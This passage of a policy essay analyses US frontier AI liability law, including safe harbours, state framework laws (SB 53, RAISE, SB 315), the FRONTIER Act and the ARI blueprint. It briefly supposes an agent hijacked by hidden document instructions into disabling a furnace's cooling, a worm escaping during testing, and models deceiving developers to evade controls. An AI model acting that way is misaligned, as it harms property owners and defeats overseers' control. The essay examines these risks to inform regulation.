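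Legislators postponed the start of the law to June 2026 and then replaced it that year, removing both the protections and the duty of care. The loss of the protections matters much less than it would have if the duty had remained, because companies don't need a defence against a claim that nobody can bring. In the earlier notation, the chance of paying under that statute, *p*, has fallen to zero, so the value of *q* makes no difference. Companies still face ordinary discrimination and consumer law, to which the 2024 protections had not applied.

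The people these systems are used to assess lost more than the companies did. A lender that had planned to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 to qualify for the defence now has less reason to do so, and the general law does not require it to look for bias before a customer complains. Colorado also came closer than any other state to testing a broad duty of care with a safe harbour, but it abandoned that approach, so other legislatures have no decided cases to learn from.

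### The federal argument

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for federal regulation of the most advanced models, and proposed that complying with it should confer no safe harbour. In the parts that the California Assembly committee quoted, the company relied on independent evaluation to keep developers careful. Within six months of the law's enactment, large developers would have to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer's estimate of its risks. Because the evaluator could criticise the content of the developer's assessment, this review would be more likely to reveal omissions than California's audits of internal controls.

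Without a safe harbour, laggards have less to gain, but this objection is weaker when evaluation is compulsory. A voluntary scheme such as California's needs a reward to persuade companies to take part, whereas under Anthropic's proposal the government would require them to. Anthropic also already publishes risk reports and works with outside evaluators, so it would give up less by forgoing protection than a rival starting from nothing.

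It is hard to write a federal law that gives developers no safe harbour. In an essay published alongside the framework, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aeroplanes and drugs and argued that the government should block the release of models that fail safety tests. In the United States, approval of that kind can itself protect a manufacturer from liability, as *Riegel* shows for medical devices. A statute that did not mention liability could still have this effect, and even a clause preserving liability may not prevent it. In *Geier*, the car-safety statute provided that complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability, but the Supreme Court still barred the claim because the federal standard gave manufacturers a choice of designs. To leave juries free to find an approved model unsafe, Congress would therefore need to state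 that its tests are a minimum and that states may demand more.

A draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October 2026 and drew criticism. In this or any other federal bill, the preemption clauses are more informative than a sentence disclaiming a safe harbour, because they can restore most of the protection that the sentence disclaims.

In its March 2026 recommendations to Congress, the Trump administration proposed that states should not be able to penalise AI developers for unlawful acts that other people commit with their models. This rule would protect developers whether or not they followed any standard, so it is not a safe harbour and gives careless developers no reason to improve. It would also not protect a developer whose own agent broke into another company's computers, since no outsider would be to blame. The Senate's RISE Act, by contrast, would grant developers immunity only if they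 met certain conditions.

### A danger discovered after the certificate

A developer has usually not been negligent if nobody could have discovered the risk that caused the harm. So protection matters most after someone discovers a risk and before the standard takes account of it, when a careless developer might put off steps that a careful one would take.

Suppose a developer obtains a certificate for an AI agent in January. In March, researchers publish a paper showing that hidden instructions in a document can make the agent change industrial settings. The developer reads the paper but does nothing, and the certifier has not yet revised its tests. In June, an attacker uses this method to switch off the cooling on a factory's furnace, which destroys the furnace. The factory's owner sues the developer for negligence.

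| Protection | What it does for the developer in June |
|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 text | Defeats the claim, unless the owner proves intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 text | Little, because the researchers' paper is evidence against the presumption |
| SB 813 as enacted | Lets the jury weigh the audit alongside the paper |
| SB 3444 | Nothing for one furnace; above $1 billion of damage, defeats the claim unless the developer was reckless |
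| Texas defence | Nothing against a private claim |
| Colorado's 2024 protections | Nothing, because they concerned discrimination |

The March 2025 text performs worst, because the developer's three months of knowing about the danger fall far short of showing that it intended the harm. SB 3444 does a little better, because a person who consciously ignores a serious known risk may be reckless, and the developer had read the paper. If the paper had come out in July instead, the owner would have had no such evidence of recklessness, and the bill would have protected the developer completely from a claim large enough to qualify, even if ordinary testing would have revealed the trick.

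The result is different for the worm that escaped during testing. California's 2025 defence required the model to have a certificate when the harm occurred, and a developer would probably not yet have one for a model it was still testing. The defence would then have failed however good the containment was. SB 3444 based its protection on published documents, so a developer might have qualified if it had already published what the bill required for that model.

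A simple repair to California's original defence would be to add a clause like the one in Utah's data-breach law, which removes a company's defence if it had actual notice of a threat and did not act within a reasonable time. The defence would then have protected the agent's developer in February and stopped protecting it some weeks after the paper appeared, without any change to the certifier's standards. Unlike Utah's, the clause would have to cover dangers that the developer's own testing reveals, because frontier developers often learn about a new ability before anyone else. Compulsory testing by outsiders, as in Anthropic's proposal, would make it much harder for a developer to avoid the clause by testing less.

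## US frontier AI laws built on frameworks that developers write themselves

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require each large developer to write, publish and follow its own frontier AI framework. The laws neither include a regulator's standard nor shield developers from lawsuits. The state can penalise a developer for breaking the commitments in its framework, but generally not for making weak ones.

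### One design in three states

The three laws address catastrophic risks from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The harm must come from the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

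A framework under SB 53 must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, protection of model weights (the parameters that make a model work) and response to incidents. Another is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name any such standard. While SB 53 was still a bill, California Legislature staff wrote that it simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Published standards are exemplars under this law because a developer can adopt one, adapt it or explain why it prefers something else.

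The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same topics but requires the description to be "in detail". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, New York's financial regulator, which administers the Act, can also make rules and consider further publication requirements. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires an annual outside audit. The law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the differences.

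| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

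The ten topics go out of date slowly because they are mostly processes. One of them, which is close to the danger that the imaginary company with the escaped worm overlooked, requires a developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The company would therefore have had to write something relevant before its test. If it had promised to test dangerous models only on isolated machines, the attorney general could penalise it for breaking that promise. If it had promised "appropriate" precautions, the attorney general would have to argue about what the company's own word meant.

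SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework, provided it does so publicly. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

Incident reports are a weak check on frameworks that miss a danger, because California defines critical incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A worm that damaged computers without hurting anyone would still count if the damage exceeded $1 billion, or if the model had deceived its developer to get round controls and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state might never hear of an escape that met neither condition, although it would be an excellent warning.

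### What a written promise adds

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both have a clause under which their duties add to those in other laws and do not limit existing rights. A developer that follows its framework perfectly can therefore still lose a negligence case, and the plaintiff does not first have to rebut a presumption in the developer's favour.

The penalty gives a developer a small extra reason to keep a specific promise. In the earlier example, a developer with a 25% chance of having to pay for a harm expected to lose $2.5 million, so it did not spend $3 million on a fix. Now suppose its framework had promised the fix, and let *r* be the chance that the attorney general discovers and proves the breach and obtains the full $1 million. The developer keeps its promise if

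$2.5 million + *r* × $1 million > $3 million,

which requires *r* to exceed 50%. A state could make the penalty weightier by counting several violations. The promise may matter more in a private lawsuit, because an injured person can show the jury that the company itself thought the precaution necessary. If that raised the chance of paying from 25% to just over 30%, the developer would have reason to fix the risk even without a penalty.

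A developer that promises only "appropriate safeguards" keeps *r* close to zero. But $1 million is a small sum for companies of this size, so the penalty alone is unlikely to explain vague drafting. Caution about private lawsuits and honest uncertainty about what the next model will need probably contribute.

### When a federal rule can stand in for a state one

All three laws contain a clause that lawyers sometimes call a safe harbour. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the federal rule is then deemed to comply with California's reporting section, to the extent that it meets that rule. New York has almost the same arrangement, but developers must also send the state copies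 of their federal reports.

These clauses give legal protection for following a specified standard, so they are safe harbours in the broad sense, but very narrow ones. Suppose a thief steals a model's weights and somebody dies as a result. If the developer reports the theft under a designated federal rule, California treats it as having reported, but does not presume that its security was adequate. A presumption of conformity would help the developer show that it was.

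The clause also has a drawback for the developer. Once it has chosen the federal route, failing to meet the federal rule violates state law, even if the federal document is only guidance. A non-binding federal exemplar could thus become binding in California on a developer that chose to follow it. The state must withdraw the designation if the federal document is no longer equivalent, so relaxing the federal rule would not relax California's.

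Illinois lets developers substitute federal compliance for a wider range of state duties. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a clause that covers risk mitigation, audits and incident reports. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, the federal rule must require audits at least as rigorous as the state's. A developer could therefore replace most of its Illinois duties with federal ones, but it would still have to do equivalent work. The deemed-compliance clause in the Illinois General Assembly's stalled SB 3444 was much more generous, because meeting it would have helped a developer qualify for a shield against lawsuits.

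### Examples for developers to draw on

Developers who have to write a framework can consult several published examples. One of the earliest is the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The document presents nine processes, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, securing model weights and monitoring misuse, as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies. The government did not recommend any particular combination, and warned that some of the measures might prove infeasible or undesirable.

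The process closest to today's frameworks is "responsible capability scaling". A developer sets risk thresholds before it builds a model, commits to safeguards for each threshold, and prepares to pause if a model reaches a threshold before its safeguards are in place. The UK government also sensibly advised against treating safety as a checklist. It thought developers probably could not define tests that would reliably detect every risk, and suggested that they also consider unexpected results, expert forecasts and information from other companies. It said the list would need regular updating, but there appears to be no later edition.

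METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) arranges extracts from companies' own policies under nine headings, beside related passages from the EU's Code of Practice and SB 53. Someone drafting a section on cyber capabilities can see how several competitors worded theirs, whereas METR's sample framework gives them a single text to adapt. METR first published the comparison in August 2024, and the December 2025 edition covers updated policies and newer legal requirements. The collection is easy to keep current because the companies write most of the material. But the extracts show only what companies already promise, and a whole industry may be behind, as Learned Hand pointed out in a case about tugs without radios.

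### What comparisons of the frameworks find

By December 2025, twenty companies had agreed to publish a safety policy by joining the Seoul commitments of 2024. METR's comparison from that month covers twelve published policies.

| Element | Policies that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
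| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The policies agree more on elements that a company can describe in general terms than on commitments that could stop a project or produce an unwelcome test result. Most address biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but only those of Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list the manipulation of people, one of the four risks that signatories to the EU Code must assess.

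Counting elements does not show how demanding they are. METR counts Amazon's policy as having safeguards, and the extract it quotes commits the company to apply "appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses a threshold. xAI's policy describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". It would be hard to prove that either company had broken such a commitment.

The Future of Life Institute compared the content of five companies' 2025 frameworks with the Code of Practice. It judged that Anthropic described its safeguards as high-level outcomes without measurable protocols, and that OpenAI gave only illustrative examples. Meta did not commit to a fixed set of safeguards, and xAI's safeguards did not correspond to its thresholds. The institute found no public framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. It campaigns for stricter regulation, so its standards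 are probably high, but readers can check most of these observations against the frameworks.

Google DeepMind left out specific security measures because it expected the measures needed for each level of security to change substantially. Regulators face the same problem, and a company that fixed every technique in a binding document might end up following an obsolete one. But a developer can leave the technique open and still commit to a result, such as keeping out a named class of attacker. That commitment could be checked, whereas a promise of "appropriate safeguards" mostly cannot.

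### Compliance documents and voluntary policies

Anthropic provides the clearest example of how developers respond to binding frameworks. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework covering weapons, cyber offence, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary statement of what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond or differs from what the law requires.

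Separating the two documents could encourage ambition, because Anthropic can try out a demanding commitment in the voluntary policy without risking a penalty if it proves unworkable. But the binding document may then contain only what the company's lawyers are sure it can deliver. Finding out which has happened would require comparing the two texts commitment by commitment over several revisions, and no published study appears to have done this.

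The separation also limits one benefit of the law. Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning transparency practices as models improved or competition grew. But the duty to publish and justify changes applies to the compliance framework and probably not to the voluntary policy. In February 2026 Anthropic revised the voluntary policy and dropped its earlier promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. It argued that pausing alone while rivals continued could make the world less safe, and it added regular risk reports. Anthropic announced the change publicly, but in doing so it was following its own practice more than a legal duty. SB 53 still restricts what Anthropic can say about the voluntary policy, because developers may not make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

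Companies were already loosening and tightening their policies before any of these laws took effect. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework. These changes cannot be a response to binding frameworks, and they make it harder to attribute later changes to the law.

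OpenAI has since strengthened its internal governance by introducing safety cases and requiring a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release (*Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). The changes followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access, which suggests that the incident influenced them at least as much as state law did.

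OpenAI has also been involved in the best-known dispute over whether a company followed its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it had complied with the law. Whichever side was right, a company that writes its own rule can also claim to know best what the rule meant. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been reported so far, so it is unclear how sceptically a court would treat such a claim.

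### Room for ambition or a legal minimum

Supporters of this design can argue that it avoids critics' main objections to safe harbours, because it sets no official standard for when developers have done enough, and a developer that does more than its rivals loses no protection. Published frameworks also let employees, journalists and competitors compare companies. In an industry with only a few leading developers, one company's better idea can reach the others long before a committee could agree on it.

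The laws can also be read as turning existing practice into a legal minimum. SB 53 includes a finding that the major developers had already established frameworks voluntarily. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the more demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. New York also reduced the RAISE Act's maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

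OpenAI's lobbying also suggests that the company does not find the requirements of the three state laws very burdensome. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes its June 2026 proposal to write those requirements into federal law and bar the states from regulating separately. The requirements still have some use, because they also bind developers that had published little or nothing.

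The evidence supports the second reading for the binding documents, which need contain only what a developer is willing to promise. Developers can still be ambitious outside those documents, but this depends on their own values, their fear of lawsuits and their reaction to their latest incident. Illinois's audits will not change this much, because from 2028 auditors will check whether a developer has complied with its framework, and a vague framework is easy to comply with. To change it, somebody would also have to judge whether the framework is good enough, which is the main addition in the federal proposals.

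### The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let developers keep writing their own frameworks but require those frameworks to meet a federal minimum. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set the minimum requirements and would then have to review them at least once a year. The requirements might still not change every year, because each change would have to go through the usual public notice and comment, which can take an agency a long time, as it has at the FDA.

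The bill's quicker safeguard is the IVO. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would have to hire an IVO licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The bill defines the risk as acceptable when the anticipated benefits outweigh it. That definition leaves much to judgement, but it covers results as well as procedures. The IVO would report at least every six months.

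Several provisions deal with update lag. An applicant for a licence must explain how its methods will keep pace with technology, and the Under Secretary must revoke the licence if technology makes those methods obsolete. California dropped a similar ground from SB 813, its law on voluntary verifiers. If an IVO decides that new information or an unexpected capability has invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it must report this within seven days. The developer then has 21 days to send the government its response, along with the IVO's opinion of that response.

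In the furnace example, the developer's formal response could come within a few weeks of the IVO's decision that its earlier finding no longer holds, without any change to the minimum requirements. The weak point is that the seven days begin only when the IVO reaches its decision, so an IVO that does not read the research faces no deadline.

The bill gives IVOs mixed incentives. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a strong reason to look for omissions, though it may also encourage them to protect themselves with long lists of recommendations. But the bill would also make IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. An IVO that had met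 its obligations and followed all applicable government guidelines could not, as a matter of law, have committed such misconduct. This very strong safe harbour, which the bill does not offer developers, gives IVOs a reason to treat the guidelines as a checklist.

The bill's reporting rules would also improve on the states'. Any loss of control of a frontier model would count as a critical incident, even if it hurt no one, so the developer would have to report the worm within 72 hours. The Under Secretary could then order an extra assessment. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on it for 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

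The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending above which the bill applies, but could not lower them. If a more efficient training method produced an equally dangerous model with computing power below the threshold, only Congress could change the law to cover it.

The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, a congresswoman backing the bill, this clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, which should include ordinary negligence law. Because the bill does not clearly state that compliance is no defence, a developer could argue, as the car maker did in *Geier*, that a particular claim conflicts with federal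 policy. The argument would be harder to win here, since the bill describes its requirements as minimums. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The ARI blueprint

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would give government a larger role. Developers would still write frameworks, but a regulator would set binding standards for what they must contain and update these on a fixed cycle. The frameworks would have to cover weapons, cyber offence, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The regulator could add risks to this list but not remove them.

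ARI separates checking whether a developer follows its framework from checking whether the framework is adequate. Accredited private verifiers might eventually do much of the first job, but the government would always do the second. ARI would start with government examiners because no healthy market of verifiers exists yet. The lack of a healthy market is also a serious practical objection to the FRONTIER Act, although the bill delays its requirement until a year after the first suitable IVO has a licence.

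| | State laws | FRONTIER Act bill | ARI blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether a framework is adequate | Nobody in advance | Licensed private verifier | Government |
| How the minimum changes | No minimum safeguards | Yearly review | Fixed cycle, without lowering the level of safety |
| Effect of compliance on lawsuits | No protection in California or New York | No protection stated for developers | Expressly no protection |
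| Whether states may demand more | Each state decides | Not on the subjects the bill covers | Yes |

The blueprint rules out "immunity, safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" for developers, regardless of examination results. It also treats verifiers' liability more carefully than the bill does. Verifiers could have some protection while government examiners duplicate their work, but would lose it as the public came to depend on the verifiers.

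ARI wants standards to rise as safety science improves. If one developer demonstrates a better safeguard, the regulator could require it of every developer in the next cycle. This would stop the standard from settling at the industry average, but its effect on innovation is uncertain. A developer might welcome a rule that forces its rivals to match it, or might keep a costly safeguard quiet to avoid being bound by it. Government examiners inside the company would make such a safeguard difficult to hide.

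The plan depends on the regulator having enough skilled staff, as Schuett and colleagues' proposal does. ARI accepts that fixed standards may fail to anticipate a danger, and would let senior officials order a halt to development or the recall of a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had by then asked a court to extend it. The blueprint sets out principles but no statutory text, so it does not yet settle the wording that determines how such powers work in practice.

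### The White House accord

Minimum standards may arrive sooner by a voluntary route. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September 2026.

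Nobody appears to have announced a safe harbour, a presumption or a penalty attached to these standards. The commitments are voluntary, so the standards will probably have no legal effect of their own. But if a developer writes them into its SB 53 framework, California can penalise it for not following them. The standards are less likely to qualify as a federal substitute under California's and New York's laws, because both states accept only documents that cover incident reporting, and standards for internal controls may not.

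The standards could also be used as evidence in a negligence case, like other industry standards. They would probably count most against a company that had agreed to a minimum and then failed to meet it.
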